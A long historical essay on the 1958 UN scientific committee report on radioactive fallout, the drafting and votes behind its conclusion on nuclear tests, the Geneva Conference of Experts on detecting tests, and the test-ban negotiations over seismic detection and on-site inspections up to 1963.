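The weak point in Zorin's claim is the phrase "within a single generation", because strontium takes decades to build up in soil and bone, and most genetic harm appears in later generations. In the working paper's calculation for a rice diet, 30 more years of tests at the average pace would bring the highest lifetime marrow dose to only 44 per cent of the level it would reach if testing never stopped. On pessimistic assumptions, 30 years of testing might eventually cause millions of cases, but most of the victims would fall ill or be born after those 30 years. Zorin also used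 a single number for a range whose upper end was at least 35 times its lower end. For leukaemia, the lower end was really zero, because there might be a threshold dose below which radiation does not cause the disease.

In May 1959 an American official, Dr Dunham, gave a much lower figure. He told a congressional subcommittee that fallout caused about 500 "tragedies" a year, by which he meant cancer, leukaemia, hereditary defects, stillbirths and similar cases. According to the newspaper report *Effect of Fallout*, a spokesman for the subcommittee's technical staff said that further tests at the 1957–58 rate might quadruple this, to about 2,000 a year. If that is a world total, it is very close to the sum of the working paper's lowest estimates, 820 cases of leukaemia and 1,140 of genetic harm. The Soviet and American figures differ by a factor of about 60.

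### What later research changed

The first doubts came in the same debate in which Zorin gave his figure. Rolf Sievert of Sweden told the First Committee that recent work had cast doubt on the assumption that mutations remain proportional to the dose when the dose is very small and spread over a long time. He said that if leukaemia also began with mutations, in ordinary body cells, the long-term effects of small amounts of caesium and strontium might prove negligible. But according to the United Nations record, he also reported that some fallout consisted of intensely radioactive particles that could within hours destroy any cells they touched, and that amounts of fallout in Sweden had recently been unusually large.

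Sievert was right to question the assumption that the speed of exposure made no difference. By the early 1960s new data suggested that continuous low-level radiation produced between a sixth and a quarter as many gene mutations as the same dose given quickly. That would reduce the working paper's highest genetic estimate, 45,600 cases for each year of tests, to roughly 8,000 to 11,000. The data also implied that genetic damage could heal to some extent, as other radiation damage did, though geneticists had supposed it could not.

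The larger change concerns inherited harm in people. No study has demonstrated an increase in hereditary disease in any human population exposed to radiation, including the children of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Radiation clearly causes inherited harm in animals, so it may still do so in humans, but the human evidence is hard to reconcile with the committee's highest 1958 estimates, though compatible with its lowest. For illustration, assume that both parents received 40 rem and that the first generation shows a tenth of the final effect. With a doubling dose of 10 rem and 4 per cent of births at stake, there would be 16 more affected children in every thousand, which a study of tens of thousands of families should detect. With a doubling dose of 100 rem and 1 per cent at stake, there would be fewer than one in every two thousand, which such a study would probably miss.

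Estimates of cancer risk, by contrast, were later revised upward. Doctors who kept following the bomb survivors found increases in many kinds of tumour besides leukaemia. Most of these take longer to appear, so there was little sign of them in 1958, but over the survivors' lifetimes they have outnumbered the leukaemias. The working paper's count of somatic harm was therefore too low, possibly by a wide margin. Scientists in the 1950s worried mainly about fallout's effect on future generations, but today the main concern about low doses is cancer in the people exposed.

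The threshold question remains open at the doses most people received from fallout. By 1964 UNSCEAR thought studies of children X-rayed in the womb offered an important suggestion that even a few rads might cause cancer under certain conditions. If so, there could be no threshold anywhere near 400 rem for a foetus. Those who set radiation standards have generally continued to assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no safe level. Many scientists think this assumption overstates the danger of very small doses of X-rays and gamma rays, and some think it understates the danger.

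Campaigners against nuclear weapons usually state the matter more firmly. An article republished by SpaceWar in January 2026, about an advocacy report on nuclear tests, quotes a speaker as saying that there is no level of radiation without effects. That is a reasonable rule for protecting people, but no one has observed the effects of a few millirem a year, and the number of people made ill by worldwide fallout still has to be calculated in much the same way as in the working paper.

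## How the committee worded its conclusion on nuclear tests

The committee held five sessions between March 1956 and June 1958. By the end, its fifteen members agreed on the doses and the range of possible harm, but they found it much harder to agree on what to write about the tests themselves. The argument centered on paragraph 54 of chapter VII, the report's last chapter.

### The Assembly asks for the report

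The committee published little in its first year and a half. UNSCEAR's *1st yearly progress report of the Scientific Committee* (1956), dated 17 November, is eleven pages long. A year later Czechoslovakia brought the subject back to the General Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 894th Meeting* (1957) records a long speech by the Czechoslovak delegate, Václav David, who wanted the tests to stop at once and without conditions. He argued that nobody should add to the risk from a harmful agent before knowing the full extent of its effects.

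David also proposed that the United Nations hold a conference of scientists from all over the world on radiation and health by the beginning of 1959. He said the committee had not fully managed the yearly summaries that the Assembly wanted, and that a conference could start from its final report, which he expected in July 1958. Other delegates had suggested waiting to see the report first, but David thought that would delay the conference until 1960. James Wadsworth replied for the United States that the UN had hardly been idle. The committee had been at work for two years and had helped start a worldwide programme for sampling fallout, he said, and his government had sent it more than thirty reports.

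The Assembly did not call the conference. In resolution 1147 (XII), adopted on 14 November 1957, it asked the committee to finish its report "at the earliest possible date". According to the United Nations, the Assembly also wanted the report to go to every member state and to the second international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and it put the report on its own agenda for autumn 1958.

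The resolution can't have changed the timetable much, because the committee already had a deadline of 1 July 1958 and finished 18 days early. But the members now knew that diplomats would debate their wording within months, at a session where those diplomats would also be arguing about disarmament.

### Two drafts that failed

The last session met in New York from 9 to 13 June 1958. The Soviet Union had announced at the end of March that it was suspending its tests, while the United States was in the middle of a long series in the Pacific. An immediate halt would therefore have interrupted the American series while requiring no change from the Soviet Union that month.

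On the final day, the member for the United Arab Republic, A. Halawani, warned that French tests in the Sahara would gravely endanger African countries because sandstorms would spread the contamination. The United Nations record of the later Assembly debate mentions his statement. France had a seat on the committee and was preparing its first nuclear explosion, which took place in the Sahara in 1960.

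For paragraph 54 the Soviet member proposed that the committee call for the "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons". The Indian member had a different proposal, a declaration that tests were at present the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. Both failed, and the committee recorded the votes in footnotes to the report. The N.Z. Press Association reported them country by country, and each of its lists accounts for all fifteen members. (The United Arab Republic, a union of Egypt and Syria formed that February, had taken over Egypt's seat.)

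| Members | Soviet draft | Indian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic | For | Abstained |
| Brazil, France, Japan, United States | Against | For |
| Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom | Against | Against |
| Canada | Against | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Belgium | Abstained | Abstained |
| Result | 3 for, 10 against, 2 abstentions | 5 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions |

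The vote on the Soviet draft did not reliably reflect governments' views on the tests. India abstained, although it had been asking for a standstill in testing since 1954. Japan's government had also appealed to the testing powers to stop, but its member voted against the draft.

The vote on the Indian draft is stranger. As the newspaper reported it, the draft stated a fact, made no demand, and was hard to dispute. X-rays contaminate nothing, so they did not come into the comparison. The only other sources of contamination the committee discussed were radioactive waste and accidents, and chapter III of its report described the doses from both as negligible at the time. (The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) reprints the passage.) Yet only a third of the members voted for the draft. Of the three nuclear powers, the United States voted for it,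 Britain voted against it, and the Soviet Union abstained.

India's draft would have passed by 8 votes to 5 if the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic had supported it. It is unclear why they did not, but they may have thought a statement about contamination alone was worth little compared with their own demand. The American vote is easier to explain, because the sentence was true and did not commit anyone to anything.

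### The text they adopted

The paragraph that the members finally accepted makes five points, which the N.Z. Press Association printed in full:

1. Contamination from nuclear weapon explosions is "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels".
2. It brings "new and largely unknown hazards" to people alive now and to later generations, and the people at risk have no control over these hazards.
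3. All steps to minimise the irradiation of human populations "will act to the benefit of human health".
4. Those steps include avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and also "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons".
5. The effective control of all these sources depends on national and international decisions "which lie outside the scope of its work".

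Points 1 and 2 are findings. The phrase "growing increment" is close to what India had asked for, except that the committee did not rank tests against other sources of contamination. The remark about control is also a finding, although the members surely included it for a moral reason. Patients can refuse an X-ray, but people in cities such as Tokyo or Stockholm had no way to avoid fallout carried by rain. In 1955 the Soviet delegate had used this difference to argue for treating bombs separately from peaceful uses.

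In point 3, its central conclusion, the committee stated that less radiation is better, but not how much better. People with very different views of the danger could accept this, because it holds whether the true harm lies near the bottom of the committee's range or near the top. The members also did not have to settle whether leukaemia has a threshold, because a lower dose to the reproductive organs would do some good even if it does.

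Such a conclusion does not help a government weigh the benefit against anything else. A minister could accept it in full and still believe that better weapons justified a few cases of disease, or a few thousand.

Points 3 and 4 together imply that ending contamination by nuclear explosions would benefit health, because it would reduce irradiation. The committee almost stated this explicitly. Concluding that governments should stop testing requires a further premise, that the health benefit outweighs whatever the tests are for. In point 5 the members declined to assert that premise, on which they had no evidence and, as radiation scientists, no special competence to judge.

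Elsewhere in its conclusions, the committee gave a reason to act quickly. Because radiation injuries take so long to appear, it thought it important to consider how quickly human action could change the level of exposure. People could alter medical and occupational exposure and weapons testing, but not natural radiation or fallout already in the stratosphere. Read with paragraph 54, this implies that every month of further testing added fallout that no later decision could remove, though the committee again left readers to infer this.

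### Contamination and tests

The Soviet draft referred to "test explosions", while the adopted text, paragraph 54, refers to contamination. A test sealed deep underground adds nothing to worldwide fallout if nothing leaks out. The United States had carried out its first fully contained underground test in Nevada in September 1957, nine months before the committee's last session. A government that moved all its tests underground would have done everything that paragraph 54 describes as good for health while still breaching the Soviet text.

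The members may not have had this distinction in mind. Their subject was contamination, so they could naturally have chosen that word without thinking about underground tests. Still, the three powers settled on the same distinction in 1963.

The wording is also broader than the Soviet draft in that it covers all explosions of nuclear weapons. It would therefore apply to their use in war, where fallout would be a small part of the harm near the targets but could still reach countries not involved in the war.

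"Effective control" in point 5 also had two meanings in 1958. In hospitals it meant shielding, training and better X-ray machines, while in disarmament talks it meant inspection. Governments had been arguing for years about whether they could verify a test ban, and Western delegates routinely insisted on effective control as a condition for one. By treating effective control as outside its work, the committee avoided taking a side on that condition.

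### X-rays and bombs in one sentence

Point 4 covers medical X-rays and nuclear weapons tests in the same sentence. This helped both sides agree, because it made the statement about weapons look like one case of a rule doctors already accepted, that unnecessary exposure should be avoided. Medical doses were also much larger on average than those from fallout. A scientist from a testing country who accepted this rule for X-rays would have found it awkward to reject it for fallout.

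Each side could then emphasise the half it preferred. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate recommended the report in the Assembly that December as a guide for doctors, engineers and others who worked with radiation. Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union told the same meeting that the committee had found it imperative to halt contamination by tests, although he admitted that the Soviet draft had made the point more directly. "Imperative" was much stronger than anything in paragraph 54. The committee had used the word elsewhere to describe the need to collect data on people who live or work with low levels of radiation.

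Someone who read the sentence quickly could take medical exposure and exposure to fallout to be equivalent, although patients usually benefit from the dose and people exposed to fallout do not. American officials had been comparing fallout with natural radiation for years. Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025) argue in *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* that they did so to make the new contamination seem normal. Comparing fallout with medical exposure could serve the same purpose.

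But the sentence is harsher on the testing powers than its balanced structure suggests. For medicine and industry, the committee recommended avoiding "unnecessary" exposure, which implies that some exposure is necessary. For weapons, it wrote of the cessation of contamination, without allowing for a necessary amount. The testing powers accepted this wording, whoever proposed it.

### What the committee was willing to recommend

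In a non-prescriptive assessment, the writers report findings that bear on a decision but leave the decision to others. Paragraph 54 is a good example, though the report as a whole fits this description less well.

In chapter VI, on genetics, the committee concluded that exposures to radiation "should be reduced wherever possible", and that the benefits and hazards of medical and industrial procedures that raised the exposure of whole populations "should be carefully weighed". In chapter VII, it reminded readers that mutations give the present generation a responsibility towards later ones, and stated that it is important to minimise undue exposure for the sake of people not yet born. These passages, all of which advise people on what they ought to do, are in the extracts that the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee reprinted.

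The committee was prepared to advise doctors and factory managers. Arguably it also advised governments on testing, if the general rule in chapter VI is combined with the list of steps in paragraph 54. Under the rule, exposure should be reduced wherever possible, and the steps that would reduce it include ending contamination by weapons. The nuclear powers disputed whether a halt to testing was possible, however, so they could accept the rule without accepting a halt. The committee never directly said that contamination by weapons should end, and ten members voted against saying so when the Soviet draft proposed it.

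There is a fair defence of this distinction. Many members had professional knowledge of medical exposure and could judge both the benefits and the possible harms of an X-ray, but they could judge only the possible harms of a weapon test. Even so, the distinction separated nuclear tests from the other subjects much more than it separated findings from advice.

The committee disclosed its disagreement in the report's footnotes. It could have appeared more united by leaving the defeated proposals in its minutes, where few people would have looked. The footnotes showed readers what the Soviet Union had asked for, who had refused, and that the United States had been willing to describe weapon tests as the main source of rising contamination. They probably also helped to secure Soviet consent, since the Soviet Union could vote for the whole report while keeping its own position in print. The committee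 adopted the report unanimously.

The governments concerned took the disclaimer literally. On 18 June, five days after the session ended, Lewis Strauss told the other members of the Atomic Energy Commission that Eisenhower and the Secretary of State had approved the commission's request for more test explosions.

### Sievert's explanation, and the historians'

Rolf Sievert spoke for Sweden when the Assembly took up the report. According to the United Nations, he said the differences over paragraph 54 had been mainly about how to interpret the committee's terms of reference and did not affect its unanimity on the science. He attributed the harmony among the members to the strictly scientific nature of their discussions.

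The vote on the Soviet draft supports him. Resolution 913 had left open whether the committee could take a joint view on testing, so the members could disagree about it in good faith. If they had been voting only on whether tests should stop, India would hardly have abstained and Japan would hardly have voted no. Both choices make sense if those members wanted the tests to end but doubted that a committee of scientists should demand it. India may also have preferred to stay between the two blocs. After losing the vote, Zorin told the Assembly that the committee's existing terms were fully adequate, and he did not ask for wider ones.

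Sievert's explanation works less well for the Indian draft. The committee plainly had the right to identify the main source of contamination, and had practically done so in chapter III of its report. But five members, including Sweden, voted against the statement. They probably thought it singled out the tests, and disliked the emphasis. They can't have objected that it was false, and it is hard to see how it exceeded the terms of reference. Because the report was about to go before the General Assembly, the choice of emphasis was political, even though scientists made it.

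Historians have generally been more suspicious than Sievert. Herran (2013), in *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques for controlling the committee's scientific debate and public image. He also notes that the networks for measuring radioactivity began in the late 1940s as military surveillance. Their origin matters because the committee had no instruments of its own. About a fifth of the reports and papers it received came from the United States, and the Indian delegate complained to the Assembly that a few countries had supplied most of the main data and that their values for strontium-90 differed considerably. But Herran also finds that working together led the scientists to form an international network that claimed to be objective and politically independent. The members could have been under pressure from their governments and still have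 come to trust one another's measurements.

Jacob Hamblin's *A Dispassionate and Objective Effort* (2007) describes how scientists in the United States negotiated the National Academy of Sciences' 1956 study, which also had a reputation for detachment. This history makes it less surprising that scientists on a committee of governments bargained over words, though it is not evidence about paragraph 54.

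Lindee and colleagues make the case most broadly. In 2006 Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called UNSCEAR's reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific", praise they consider hyperbolic. They argue that radiation protection has always been negotiated among states, agencies, experts and industries, usually with little or no say for the people exposed. Most of their book is about Blix's former agency and the setting of safety standards. Setting standards requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which leaves more to negotiate than estimating how much strontium has fallen on a field.

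The signs of bargaining are much clearer in paragraph 54, where the members were choosing how to describe the tests and what to mention alongside them, than in the estimates behind it. If the members had also bargained over the estimates, one would expect the figures to favour the testing powers, who had more scientists and more data. But the committee's marrow doses were about twice those in the working paper, and the members printed the much higher dose for rice eaters even though American diplomats were worried about the public reaction. This does not prove that bargaining left the estimates unaffected, since governments also influenced what the committee measured.

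## Reception of the report and the opening of test-ban talks in 1958

The committee finished its report in June 1958, but the UN did not release it until 10 August. By then another group of scientists had been meeting in Geneva for almost six weeks to determine whether governments could detect one another's nuclear tests. Their conclusions came out less than two weeks after the fallout report, and both documents became part of the debate over a test ban.

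| Date in 1958 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The Soviet Union announces a halt to its tests |
| 1 July | The Conference of Experts opens in Geneva |
| 10 August | The UN releases the committee's report |
| 21 August | The Conference of Experts ends with an agreed report |
| 22 August | Eisenhower offers talks and a one-year pause in testing |
| 30 September | The Soviet Union resumes testing |
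| 31 October | Test-ban talks open in Geneva and the Western pause begins |
| 3 November | The Soviet Union carries out its last test before the moratorium |
| 5 to 8 December | The First Committee debates the fallout report |

### What the Conference of Experts was for

The Soviet halt put the United States in an awkward position, because public opposition to testing was already strong. In January the American chemist Linus Pauling had given the UN Secretary-General a petition against the tests, signed by more than nine thousand scientists from 43 countries. Eisenhower maintained that he could not give up testing unless governments also agreed on other limits, above all an end to producing nuclear weapons. But he had also suggested that technical experts from both sides discuss how to police an agreement. After the Soviet announcement, he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister,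 agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a meeting of experts (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

The conference's task was to study how to detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend tests. The health effects of fallout were outside its scope. The scientists discussed radioactive debris only as evidence, because it is the one certain proof that an explosion was nuclear. They agreed that debris would be easier to detect once testing had stopped and the air had become cleaner.

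*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) is the fullest account of the meeting and draws on interviews with Eisenhower and many of the American scientists. The US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told the American experts to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job". He did not tell them how large a secret test the United States could accept missing, although the size of any detection network depended on that limit. The Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, wanted the conference to accept from the start that its purpose was to bring about a ban. The Western side refused, and the two sides settled on a mostly Western agenda.

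### What the experts concluded

An explosion in the open air produces a pressure wave, a radio signal and a cloud of debris that instruments can detect from far away. The experts readily agreed about the first two, but disagreed over whether collecting debris required aircraft, which would have to fly over Soviet territory. They eventually recommended using mainly weather flights over the oceans. Over land, a country's own aircraft could follow routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board if necessary.

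Underground tests were much harder to identify, because the debris stays in the ground and the only sign at a distance is a tremor like that of an earthquake. The best way to tell the two apart was by the direction of the first ground movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so a clear initial pull rules out an explosion. Background noise can hide that first movement if the tremor is weak. The scientists also had only one underground nuclear explosion to work from, the Nevada test of September 1957. Investigators knew exactly where that bomb had gone off but still took more than two months to find radioactive material from it.

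The number of monitoring stations, or control posts, depended on the smallest explosion the network had to catch. Jacobson and Stein describe three proposals (a kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons):

- The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 posts. Western scientists calculated that these would detect and identify 90 per cent of underground explosions of 20 kilotons, half of those of 5 kilotons, and 5 per cent of those of 1 kiloton.
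- Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that catching 90 per cent of underground explosions of 1 kiloton would take about 650 posts.
- On 5 August William Penney of Britain presented a compromise of about 170 posts on land, plus several ships.

The two sides agreed on a version of Penney's network on 11 August, the day after the UN released the fallout report. The network would have a good chance of detecting atmospheric explosions down to 1 kiloton. It could also identify as natural about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton underground explosion, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to 1 kiloton. Burr and Montford say this meant the network could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, but the percentage in Penney's proposal applied to earthquakes.

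Even with this network, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year of about that strength would remain indistinguishable from explosions. The international control body could send inspectors to the site to settle such cases. The experts estimated that each post would need about 30 staff. They did not decide which countries the staff should come from and gave few details about how the control body would choose sites to inspect, and both issues later caused a great deal of trouble.

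In their communiqué of 21 August, the experts declared it "technically feasible" to set up a "workable and effective" control system, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Jacobson and Stein suspect that most people overlooked the qualification, and wonder whether scientists should have endorsed such a definite international document with so little data. James Fisk, the leading Western scientist, had suggested describing all three networks with their strengths and weaknesses, but his Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only one. For the next three years, negotiators used a figure of 170 to 180 posts as their fixed starting point. The UN committee had published ranges, which were less convenient for diplomats but easier to revise when new evidence came in.

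Underground tests were the hardest to detect and spread the least fallout. A ban on atmospheric tests would have stopped the source of nearly all the contamination the committee described, and the experts were fairly confident that violations could be detected. But in 1958 both sides were discussing a ban on all tests, so the technical argument was mostly about underground tests.

### Eisenhower's offer and the last tests

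American officials were divided on how to respond to the experts' report. The State Department wanted the United States to take the lead in proposing talks, partly to avoid being caught off guard again, as it had been by the Soviet testing halt. Many American scientists wanted to build on the agreement in Geneva, and some were also deeply troubled by fallout. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission thought that a test ban without other arms control would endanger American security. France, which was developing its own bomb, told Eisenhower on 21 August that it also opposed such a ban.

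The next day Eisenhower proposed negotiations with the other nuclear powers, to begin on 31 October. If they accepted, the United States would stop testing for one year from that date, unless the Soviet Union tested again. The pause could then continue a year at a time if the inspection system was working and there was "satisfactory progress" on other major arms control measures. Britain issued a similar statement.

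The second condition was so vague that it gave Washington a way out at the end of any year. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the offer but warned that the condition cast doubt on the president's sincerity and left little hope of a treaty. According to Jacobson and Stein, no major American newspaper reported his remarks, but *Pravda* did. Khrushchev called a one-year pause meaningless because preparing the next series of tests took a year anyway. He still accepted the date for the talks, but wanted them held in Geneva instead of New York and limited to two or three weeks. The Western governments refused the time limit.

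The approaching deadline led to a rush of tests. The United States brought forward tests it had planned for later, an effort that became known as "Operation Deadline". The Soviet government said that Western testing had released it from its own promise, and it set off 14 bombs between 30 September and 25 October, half in the megaton range. The last American test took place shortly before midnight on 30 October. By a later American count, 1958 accounted for 66 of the 174 tests the United States had announced since 1945 and 23 of the 53 announced Soviet tests.

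Negotiations opened on 31 October as planned. The Soviet Union tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November, and then stopped. The moratorium thus began without a signed agreement or inspection system. At the end of November, the Soviet government still claimed the right to match every Western test since March.

The committee could not have known in June about the extra American tests or the Soviet ones. Rolf Sievert told the First Committee in December that instruments over Sweden had recently measured five times as much radioactivity in the upper atmosphere as ever before, and that the Swedish public was "justifiably concerned". The autumn tests were probably the main reason for the increase.

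### The headline and the American account

The fallout report reached New Zealand readers on 11 August under the headline "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health". The N.Z. Press Association's story likewise opened by stating that an end to nuclear weapon explosions would benefit human health. The headline is in quotation marks, but its words are not in paragraph 54 of the report, which referred to contamination rather than tests and also covered medical and industrial exposure.

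The headline was still a fair summary of what the paragraph implied about weapons. The rest of the story was also careful, and it included the committee's warning that its estimates might exaggerate the hazard. But it gave no doses or numbers of possible victims. Readers could learn from it that stopping the tests was good for health, but not whether it might prevent ten deaths a year or ten thousand.

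The American delegate, James Barco, gave the First Committee a very different account on 5 December. According to the UN's summary of his speech, he said the report's dose figures were very close to those the US National Academy of Sciences had published in 1956. He repeated UNSCEAR's caution that the effects could for now be estimated only tentatively, with wide margins of uncertainty. He then described how the report would help doctors, engineers and safety officials, and hoped that research would make it possible to master the risks of peaceful nuclear energy. He said governments now had a better basis for making "their own evaluations" of the problem. Judging by the summary, he did not mention the conclusion about ending contamination.

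Barco was right about the similarity, at least for doses to the reproductive organs. The academy's estimate for thirty years of continued testing, about 100 mrem, falls within the UN working paper's range for testing that never stopped. But the academy's figure was for Americans. Barco also left out the higher marrow dose of rice eaters, which had worried American diplomats before publication.

Neither account was false. The newspaper focused on the committee's conclusion about which actions would reduce harm, and printed the sentence about wide margins of uncertainty at the very end. Barco focused on the committee's statements about how poorly anyone could measure that harm.

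### The debate in the First Committee

The First Committee had already dealt with nuclear testing when it took up the report in December. In October the Soviet Union and India had each proposed resolutions for an immediate halt to tests, which the Western powers opposed, and the committee had voted on the test resolutions on the day the Geneva talks opened. The debate on the report was therefore about the scientists and their work, though several delegates were still thinking about the bombs.

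Arthur Lall of India, who spoke first, praised the report's estimates of the hazards from different sources of radiation, the part that Barco treated most warily. He said that no international document had attempted such estimates before and that, although approximate, they were among the report's most important features. He read the report as repeatedly emphasising an "imperative need" to reduce radiation levels throughout the world. That was stronger than paragraph 54, although the committee had also written that exposure should be reduced wherever possible. Lall argued that the committee's work was essential for at least as long as the tests continued, but he did not use the occasion to demand a halt to them.

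South Africa's delegate, Fourie, agreed about keeping the committee, but he read the report as showing that much of the existing hazard came from civil, medical and industrial uses, and concluded that the International Atomic Energy Agency should take the lead on safety standards. Both he and Sievert quoted the sentence about wide margins of uncertainty, which Sievert used to argue for more research. Sievert expected new findings to keep changing what was known, and mentioned that radiation had been in growing use, especially in medicine, for some twenty years before anyone demonstrated that it could have serious long-term effects.

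Valerian Zorin was the only speaker that morning to treat the report mainly as a case for a test ban. He said the report had political as well as scientific significance and cited a figure of 3,750,000 possible victims. He also accused the United States of testing in the Pacific in spring and summer, when winds and ocean currents carried the contamination towards Asia, while a belt of high pressure protected America from direct fallout.

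The committee's findings only partly support this accusation. Zorin also pointed out that people on rice diets took in more strontium, but the committee attributed that to food and soil, and most of the United States lay in the latitude band with the heaviest deposits. His claim about the Pacific islanders near the test sites was better supported, since they had received large doses.

He did not rely on the report in the same way in Geneva. On 4 December, the day before the debate, he had sent the UN a Soviet government declaration on the talks there. In the French text, Zorine's *Question des essais d'armes nucléaires* (1958), the Soviet government warned that tests endangered the health of millions but did not cite the committee. It repeatedly cited the Conference of Experts as proof that control was feasible, and its draft treaty called for a network of posts based on the experts' recommendations.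 The report on detection was more useful to negotiators who had to design an inspection system.

France's delegate avoided the subject of weapons, though his government was preparing to test one in the Sahara. He wanted the committee to keep its report up to date and to revise parts of it in light of new international exposure standards. He thought the World Health Organization should deal with medical radiation and other agencies with industrial radiation. Zorin, who spoke soon afterwards, raised the Sahara tests. He cited the danger from sandstorms and said Arab scientists feared that the tests would contaminate the source waters of the Nile.

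### The resolution

The main practical question was how much the committee should do in future. The Secretary-General had suggested expanding the UN's scientific work on radiation, possibly including an international monitoring service and an international laboratory. Sweden wanted stronger scientific work and closer coordination. France, South Africa and the Soviet Union objected that new tasks would duplicate the work of other bodies. Although the Soviet Union made the most use of the committee's figures, Zorin specifically opposed the monitoring service and the laboratory, which would have allowed the committee to collect its own.

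Twelve of the scientific committee's fifteen member countries, all except Brazil, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, had already submitted a draft resolution on 1 December. The debate continued on 6 December, and on 8 December the First Committee adopted the draft unanimously, with Soviet support.

The resolution, which the United Nations published in its report on the debate, commended the scientists for their valuable report, asked them to continue their "useful work", and called for more data and research to support it. It also told them to consult other agencies to avoid duplication. The sponsors had left the committee's 1955 terms of reference unchanged. Lall complained that the committee had received no information from a large part of the world, but this led to no new rule on who could supply data.

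The resolution did not mention nuclear tests. It asked everyone involved to pay attention to the committee's views and suggestions, which Barco could interpret as a request about medical uses of radiation and Zorin as one about nuclear weapons tests. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 13 December as resolution 1347 (XIII).

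## From the testing moratorium to the 1963 treaty

By December 1958, when the First Committee debated the fallout report, American, British and Soviet negotiators had been meeting in Geneva for five weeks to negotiate a treaty ending all nuclear tests. They started from the network of control posts that the Conference of Experts had designed that summer. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991) reports that the Soviet side wanted to discuss the "cessation" of tests and the Americans only their "suspension", so they settled on "discontinuance" for the name of the talks. The talks went on until January 1962 and failed, mainly over underground tests.

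### Explosions that look like earthquakes

The experts had designed their network using data from a single underground explosion. In October 1958 the United States set off several more in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II, and the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests studied the tremors. It concluded that earthquakes would be much harder to distinguish from explosions than the experts had thought. It also believed that earthquakes as strong as a small nuclear explosion were much more common than the experts had estimated, so the network would leave inspectors many more doubtful cases to settle.

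Eisenhower's science advisers announced the gist of this on 5 January 1959. The Soviet delegates called it a diversion and refused to reopen technical questions. A week later Dulles told the president that the Soviets would see the reversal as a breach of faith.

The Soviet scientists who challenged the new figures were right. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force had significantly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Some of its own scientists also had doubts, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. In the meantime, negotiators argued about inspections on the basis of the inflated estimate.

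American physicists also worked out how a government might cheat. An explosion in the middle of a very large underground cavity shakes the surrounding rock much less than one packed tightly into the rock. This technique, called decoupling, could in theory weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. According to Schmalberger, a magnitude 4 tremor could come from an explosion of 1 kiloton in hard rock, 10 kilotons in soft dry rock, or 100 kilotons in a cavity, though he thinks a decoupled explosion that large is unlikely in practice. Digging the cavity would take an enormous amount of work, and other governments might notice it. But no one could prove that decoupling was impossible, and opponents of a ban often used it as an argument.

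### The argument over inspectors

If instruments could not identify a tremor, somebody had to visit the site. The Western governments wanted an international organisation that decided by majority vote and could send a team whenever a suspicious event occurred. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would be spies, so it wanted the control posts staffed mainly by people from the host country. It also wanted decisions to be unanimous, which would have given it a veto over every inspection.

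The fear had some basis. In a White House discussion on 12 January 1959, Eisenhower and his advisers counted having "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union as a benefit in itself. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Inspection would therefore have put the Soviet Union at some disadvantage even if it never cheated. Americans did not address this in their arguments about deterrence.

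Macmillan suggested getting round the veto with a fixed number of inspections each year that no one could block. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Eisenhower on 15 May 1959. He named no figure, but wrote that "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a sobering effect. The question then was how many inspections would deter cheating.

American officials long used 20 a year as their standard figure. Burr and Montford explain that this was meant to sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 of them a year. Suppose that a government hides ten tests among those 100 tremors and that the inspectors choose sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the tests is roughly:

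- with 20 inspections, 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or 89 per cent
- with 7 inspections, 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52 per cent
- with 3 inspections, 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent

For a single hidden test, the chances are only 20, 7 and 3 per cent. Inspectors might also find nothing when they visited a site, as the long search for debris from the 1957 Nevada test had shown. But they would not choose sites at random. The statistician John Tukey was developing ways to choose the most informative sites, and intelligence reports could point to suspicious digging.

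Some in Washington doubted that 20 inspections a year were enough. In June 1959 a group of senior American officials discussed 100. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that even 100 would cover only about 5 per cent of events below 5 kilotons. The Senate was another constraint, because a treaty needed a two-thirds majority there and conservative Republicans wanted a watertight system.

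The table shows the number of inspections a year that each side was prepared to accept, as Burr and Montford and Schmalberger report them.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| April 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| August 1962 | 12 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Where the table lists no Soviet inspections, Moscow wanted each country to rely on its own instruments. By early 1963 it was also offering three automatic seismic stations in each nuclear power's territory, while the Americans wanted seven. Kennedy was privately willing to go down to six inspections, or even five.

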